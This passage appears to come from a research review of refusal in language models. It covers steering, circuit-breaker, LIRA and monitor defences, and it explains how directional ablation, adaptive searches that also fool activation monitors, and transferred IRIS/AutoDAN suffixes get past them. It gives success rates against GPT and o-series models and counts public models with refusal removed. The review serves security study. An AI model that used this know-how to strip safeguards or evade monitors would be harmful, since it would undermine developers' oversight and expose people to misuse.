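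AlphaSteer did worst against prompts written in cipher, where the steered Llama model refused only 63%. All seven attacks were existing methods, and none was designed to lower the reading of AlphaSteer's probe. Without an adaptive attack of that kind, the averages above 90% are hard to interpret as evidence of security.

Steering can also amplify the features of a sparse autoencoder that promote refusal, instead of adding a difference of means. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite 2024 work by O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that this approach is promising but makes the model less useful. Yeo and colleagues found that harm features feed into more general refusal features, so it may be possible to choose features that interfere less with other behaviour.

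### Varying how refusals begin

A third approach would make refusal less low-rank. The stable-rank lemma suggests an easy way to try this, by writing training refusals with many different openings.

Labunets tested this by teaching OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it would normally answer. The training refusals began with openings drawn in equal numbers from a pool of 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16, and Labunets trained a separate model on each pool. Labunets used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to identify which of the models' answers were refusals.

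Labunets compared the models at similar refusal rates so that the effects of ablation would be comparable. For each pool, he took the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, then ablated a single difference of means. When the pool had more openings, the activation differences had a higher stable rank and ablation removed fewer refusals. The rise in stable rank was clearest in the middle and late layers.

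The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because models with different pools needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%. Labunets tracked two runs in more detail and found that ablation had its largest effect only during a short stretch of training. He argues that the matched checkpoints fall near that peak, so the comparison tests each model when it is most vulnerable.

In another experiment, he left the model unchanged and selected sets of 80 harmful prompts that differed in how varied the openings of their refusals in the training data were. Ablation again reduced refusal less on sets with a higher stable rank, and the answers became harmful less often. But the sets contained different prompts, and a wider range of topics could also be harder to cover with one direction.

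Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts on which he tested it, which gave the attacker an advantage. However, the only attack he tested was ablating one direction, so the test was easy for the defence in that respect. If varied openings spread refusal over four directions, an attacker can try ablating all four, and Piras and colleagues found that removing several directions together defeated models that had resisted the removal of one. The defence would still help if removing more directions damaged the model's other abilities, but Labunets leaves attacks with several directions to future work.

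It is also unclear whether varied openings would help against adversarial prompts. GCG only has to make refusal less likely than an agreeable opening, whether or not refusal occupies one direction. Labunets himself considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence. Their main attraction is that a developer could add them cheaply to ordinary safety training, so the experiment would be worth repeating on a larger model with real harmful requests and a full set of attacks.

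### Changing and monitoring internal representations

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and other researchers proposed in 2024, alter a model's activations on harmful requests instead of relying on refusal. Training pushes these activations away from their original directions until the cosine similarity between old and new is low, while keeping activations for ordinary requests close to where they were. A jailbreak may therefore prevent a refusal and still get no usable answer, because the model can't continue normally from the altered state and often produces gibberish.

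In Xie and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers stopped every GCG attack on Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, but GCG still succeeded 24% of the time on Llama 2. CodeAttack succeeded 45.7% of the time on Llama 3 with circuit breakers.

On Llama 3, ablating the original model's refusal direction defeated circuit breakers on 48.0% of requests, while ablating a direction computed from the defended model did so on only 1.2%. On Llama 2, the original model's direction worked on 7.9% of requests and the defended model's on 66.0%. An adaptive evaluation therefore needs to try both, since computing the direction from the defended model doesn't guarantee a better attack.

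Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's GSM8K score from 75.44 to 42.84, but this figure is poor evidence of damage because it is probably a copying error. Their table lists exactly the same MMLU and GSM8K scores for the Mistral version.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, criticise circuit breakers for targeting the harmful output too narrowly. They tested this defence on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model write a particular hateful sentence. Automatic scoring suggested that the defence had worked, but when they read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in other words.

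Their own method, LIRA, tries to change how the model reads an instruction. Let $b$ be a harmful request that the original model $\pi_0$ refuses, and let $m$ be the same request with something added that bypasses the refusal. Training makes the new model respond to $m$ as the original responded to $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid b)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m)\big) + \text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid b)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid b)\big)$$

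KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The second term keeps the response to $b$ from drifting.

A model could reduce this loss by changing only the last steps before it generates an answer. To prevent that, Easley and Farquhar block the parts of the gradient that would change how the model processes the answer's tokens, so the correction has to happen while the model processes the request. Zhao and colleagues distinguish recognizing harm from deciding to refuse, and this correction should act closer to the recognition.

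A stronger version alternates between two training phases. The attack phase adjusts the first third of the layers until the model gives harmful answers again, and the defence phase adjusts the middle third until it stops.

Easley and Farquhar ran their attacks against the defended models, so the evaluation was partly adaptive. On Gemma 2 9B, the stronger version of LIRA blocked more than 99% of attacks by PEZ, a gradient-based prompt search. They also used an attack that can set token embeddings to values that no real token has. A person typing text cannot do this, so the attack should give an upper estimate of what a similar search over text could achieve. LIRA did better when this attack controlled the whole embedding than the comparison methods did when it controlled one thirty-second of it. Both attacks push the model towards a chosen harmful answer, but neither was designed to exploit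 a particular weakness of LIRA.

#### Monitors

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and inspect its activations for signs of a jailbreak. JBShield, a detector that works this way, failed an adaptive test when researchers re-examined it in 2026.

A monitor is vulnerable to adaptive attacks because an attacker who knows what it measures can add that measurement to the search objective and look for prompts that get both a harmful answer and a normal reading. Suppose that 10% of candidate prompts get a harmful answer and 5% of those also pass the monitor. In a fixed test, the monitor would stop 95% of successful attacks, but one candidate in 200 would still get through, and a search needs only one. Measuring more layers or more properties of the activations makes the search harder, because a prompt has to look normal on every measurement, but only another adaptive test can show how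 much harder.

### Protection against prompts and against edits

All of these defences could be worthwhile against someone who can only write prompts, since the company controls the weights and any steering or monitoring that runs alongside them. The company doesn't have that control when someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves.

AlphaSteer and activation monitors offer this second person no resistance, because they are extra steps that whoever runs the model can leave out. Rank-One Safety Injection is part of the weights, but directional ablation cancels it exactly. The matrix $I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^\top$ removes everything along $\hat{s}$, including whatever the edit added:

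$$(I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^\top)(W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top) = (I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^\top)\,W$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $\alpha$. However strong the injection, ablating the same direction gives the model that ablation would have given without it.

Refusal-feature training and DeepRefusal do better here, since both make directional ablation less effective. But ablation is only one of the edits an attacker can make. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that fine-tune the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can remove refusal from ordinary chat models.

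DeepRefusal takes about 45 minutes of training on one graphics processor. One could test whether it takes longer to undo than ordinary safety training by fine-tuning the original and defended models on the same harmful data and comparing how many steps each takes before it complies with harmful requests.

A defence also has to be in place before the weights are public. Most of these experiments used chat models that Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba had already released, so an attacker can avoid the defence by using the original model.

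## Evidence from released and deployed models

People remove refusal from open-weight models on a large scale and share the modified models online. Outsiders can't edit closed models because companies offer them only through a website or API. Most of the public evidence on closed models therefore comes from prompts that researchers found on an open model and then tried on a closed one.

### Modified models with public weights

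Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for terms that suggest someone has removed a model's safeguards. By September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (download pages, usually for one model each) with 43.1 million recorded downloads. For comparison, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million.

These figures are only a rough guide to how many people use such models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and one person may download the same model many times. About 10% of the repositories had no download figures. The search terms included "roleplay", which may have nothing to do with refusal. The journal published a two-page notice about the article in January 2026, so exact figures are worth checking against it.

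Many repositories hold copies of the same few models. For January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a company report without peer review, counts 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. A language model sorted the repositories, and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its models still circulate.

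*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models from the links between models and their training data. Its definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never learned to refuse, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had more than 19 million downloads. The total therefore doesn't measure how often people have removed refusal from models.

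Directional ablation accounts for a growing share of the modified models. A tool that automates it came out in late 2025, and 10a Labs attributes 54% of the new originals in early 2026 to that tool. New originals rose from an average of about 89 per month before the tool's release to about 338 per month afterward. Research on refusal directions has thus made it easier for people with little technical knowledge to remove refusal.

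It is less clear that this has led to more use. 10a Labs also counted new software projects built on modified models. The number of projects began to grow quickly in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and the growth coincided with improvements in the software people use to install and run models. People had also been removing refusal by fine-tuning since at least early 2024, so ablation mostly made an existing practice easier.

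### What the modified models do

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgments on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own for 99.7% of 300 sampled answers.

The 61-point gap between the 20 modified models and the five unmodified ones does not measure only the effect of removing refusal, because the modified models were not simply edited versions of those five. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the prompts. Some modified models combined ablation with further training or merged the weights of several models, so the 80% compliance rate does not measure the effect of ablation alone. Model size had no consistent effect on compliance, whereas prompt attacks on Gemma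 3 succeeded less often on larger models.

Sokhansanj concludes that removing safeguards reduces general ability only slightly, because only 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. But fluent instructions can be wrong, so a low rate of nonsense doesn't show that a model is still capable. Arditi and colleagues provide better evidence, since their ablated models scored almost as well as before on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks. Models that hobbyists have edited with less care may have lost more ability.

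There is little evidence about how modified models are used. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend them. Its classifier labelled 25% of the projects explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware, and the rest ambiguous. The largest group, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots. Most of the projects seem to be small, since together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of roughly seven each. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. These listings are evidence of criminal interest in the models, but they don't show how much harm the models have caused.

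### The lag behind closed models

The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index used for the estimate, which combines many capability benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

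An ability that first appears in a closed model, behind its company's safeguards, is available about four months later in a model that anyone can edit. Better safeguards on closed models therefore delay misuse of that ability, but they can't prevent it for long if developers keep releasing open models at the same pace.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies by subject. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards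 and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

These estimates describe the best open models, but most modified models are much smaller. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about eight billion parameters, which a home computer can run. Someone who can't rent or buy larger hardware has to wait longer for frontier-level capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

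AISI's tests also suggest that attackers often do not need to know a model's refusal directions. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. AISI adds that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights.

### Prompts that transfer to closed models

The most relevant transfer experiment is IRIS, from *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, NAACL 2025). Its objective rewards prompts that make the model likely to give the answer it would give under directional ablation, and penalises last-token activations that have a component along the refusal direction. The search ran only on Llama 3 8B, an open model used as a surrogate for the closed models.

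With white-box access to Llama 3, IRIS succeeded on 58% of harmful requests and standard GCG on 2%, as judged by Llama Guard 2. When Huang and colleagues replaced the ablated model's answer with an ordinary agreeable opening, IRIS still succeeded on about 50%, so most of the gain seems to come from the penalty on the refusal direction. Cakar and colleagues found a much smaller gain from a similar objective on Llama 2, but they ran short searches and tested suffixes meant to work on every request.

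To test transfer, Huang and colleagues produced 50 suffixes on Llama 3, chose the one that worked best on the requests used in the search, and tried it on 50 new requests. They combined IRIS with two search methods, GCG and AutoDAN. Only AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak. They again used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers.

| Model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
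| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |

AutoDAN reached 76% on GPT-4o with IRIS and 56% without it, so the internal target added 20 points, or ten of the 50 requests. A difference of this size on one model could be partly due to chance, but IRIS improved both search methods on all four models. Without a handwritten starting prompt, IRIS reached only 22% on GPT-4o.

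On reasoning models, AutoDAN with IRIS succeeded on 54% of requests for o1-mini, 48% for o1-preview and 66% for o3-mini. AutoDAN alone reached 28% on o3-mini. The same suffixes succeeded less often on HarmBench requests, with the benchmark's own classifier as the judge. They reached 56% on GPT-4o, 43% on o1-mini and 26% on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues think automated judges undercount successes, especially when an answer is in code or a foreign language.

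The refusal direction was a useful target, but not clearly the best one. Attacks on other internal targets can also transfer. SCAV, an earlier attack that uses a classifier on the surrogate's activations, had a 60% success rate on GPT-4o with one suffix. When the attacker could try all 50 suffixes on each request, SCAV succeeded on 92% of requests and AutoDAN with IRIS on 86%.

Huang and colleagues also report that IRIS succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers, compared with 2.5% for GCG. This tenfold difference overstates what the refusal direction contributes. The defended model was a version of the surrogate model, Llama 3 8B, so the prompts only had to transfer to a closely related model. The IRIS prompts also started from a handwritten jailbreak, and the GCG figure comes from the paper that introduced circuit breakers. On the other set of requests, AutoDAN's success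 rate against the same defended model was 34% without IRIS and 46% with it.

Transfer was uneven even among open models. When each suffix was tested only on the request it was made for, IRIS suffixes developed on Llama 3 succeeded on 82% to 90% of requests for Vicuna and two versions of Mistral, but on only 8% for Llama 2. Success on one closed model is therefore weak evidence about another. The closed models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and their companies have since released successors with different training, so the figures don't measure how well such prompts work on current systems.

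### Safeguards around a closed model

When Huang and colleagues tested the o1 models, the service rejected some of their prompts before they reached the model, apparently because of an input filter. The researchers expect more attacks would have succeeded without this filter, which doesn't depend on the chat model's own refusal.

A company that controls access to its model can add several. An input classifier reads the request and can block it, an output classifier reads the answer and can stop it from reaching the user, and monitoring across many conversations lets the company find and ban accounts that keep trying. A harmful answer reaches the user only if it gets past each step:

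$$P(\text{harmful answer delivered}) = a \times b \times c$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the prompt passes the input classifier, $b$ is the chance that the model then complies, and $c$ is the chance that the harmful answer passes the output classifier. Suppressing refusal raises only $b$. Suppose that $a = 0.2$ and $c = 0.3$, and that an attack raises $b$ from 0.01 to 0.76. The chance of success per attempt then rises from 0.06% to about 4.6%, so most attempts still fail.

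Account controls limit the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 4.6% chance of success, an attacker has about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 50% chance in fifteen. Banning an account after three suspicious requests therefore helps, unless the attacker can easily open another.

A prompt fitted to one model's refusal direction isn't designed to evade a separate classifier. It may be easier to detect, since gradient searches often produce strings that don't look like ordinary language. The output classifier is a further obstacle because it checks for the content the attacker wants. These are reasons to expect layered safeguards to work well against the attacks discussed here, but an attacker can search for prompts that defeat every layer at once.

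According to the UK government, expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

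Six hours of expert work is much harder than downloading a model with its refusal already removed. Jailbreaking may be harder still for real attackers, since a company presumably doesn't ban government testers for suspicious requests. However, one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with many others, who can use it until the company notices. These tests also concern jailbreaks in general, so they don't show whether a prompt that targets a refusal direction would get past the same safeguards.

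### What outsiders cannot observe

Public experiments cannot measure the refusal direction of a closed frontier model because they lack access to its activations. Attacks that transfer from open models provide only indirect evidence. A prompt that lowers the projection on Llama 3's refusal direction might work on GPT-4o because the two models represent refusal in similar ways, or because the handwritten part of the prompt is persuasive, as AutoDAN's 56% success rate without IRIS suggests. Companies could distinguish these explanations by running the transferred prompts on their own models and recording whether the projection falls. They could also ablate the direction and publish how much refusal remains, without releasing any weights.

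It is equally hard to establish how often these attacks occur. People can run open-weight models offline on their own computers, and, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) points out, the developers can't monitor what happens there. Companies that serve closed models can search their logs, but their counts will miss successful attacks that they don't detect. A company that detects a jailbreak prompt may still not know whether the attacker found it through a search on another model's activations.
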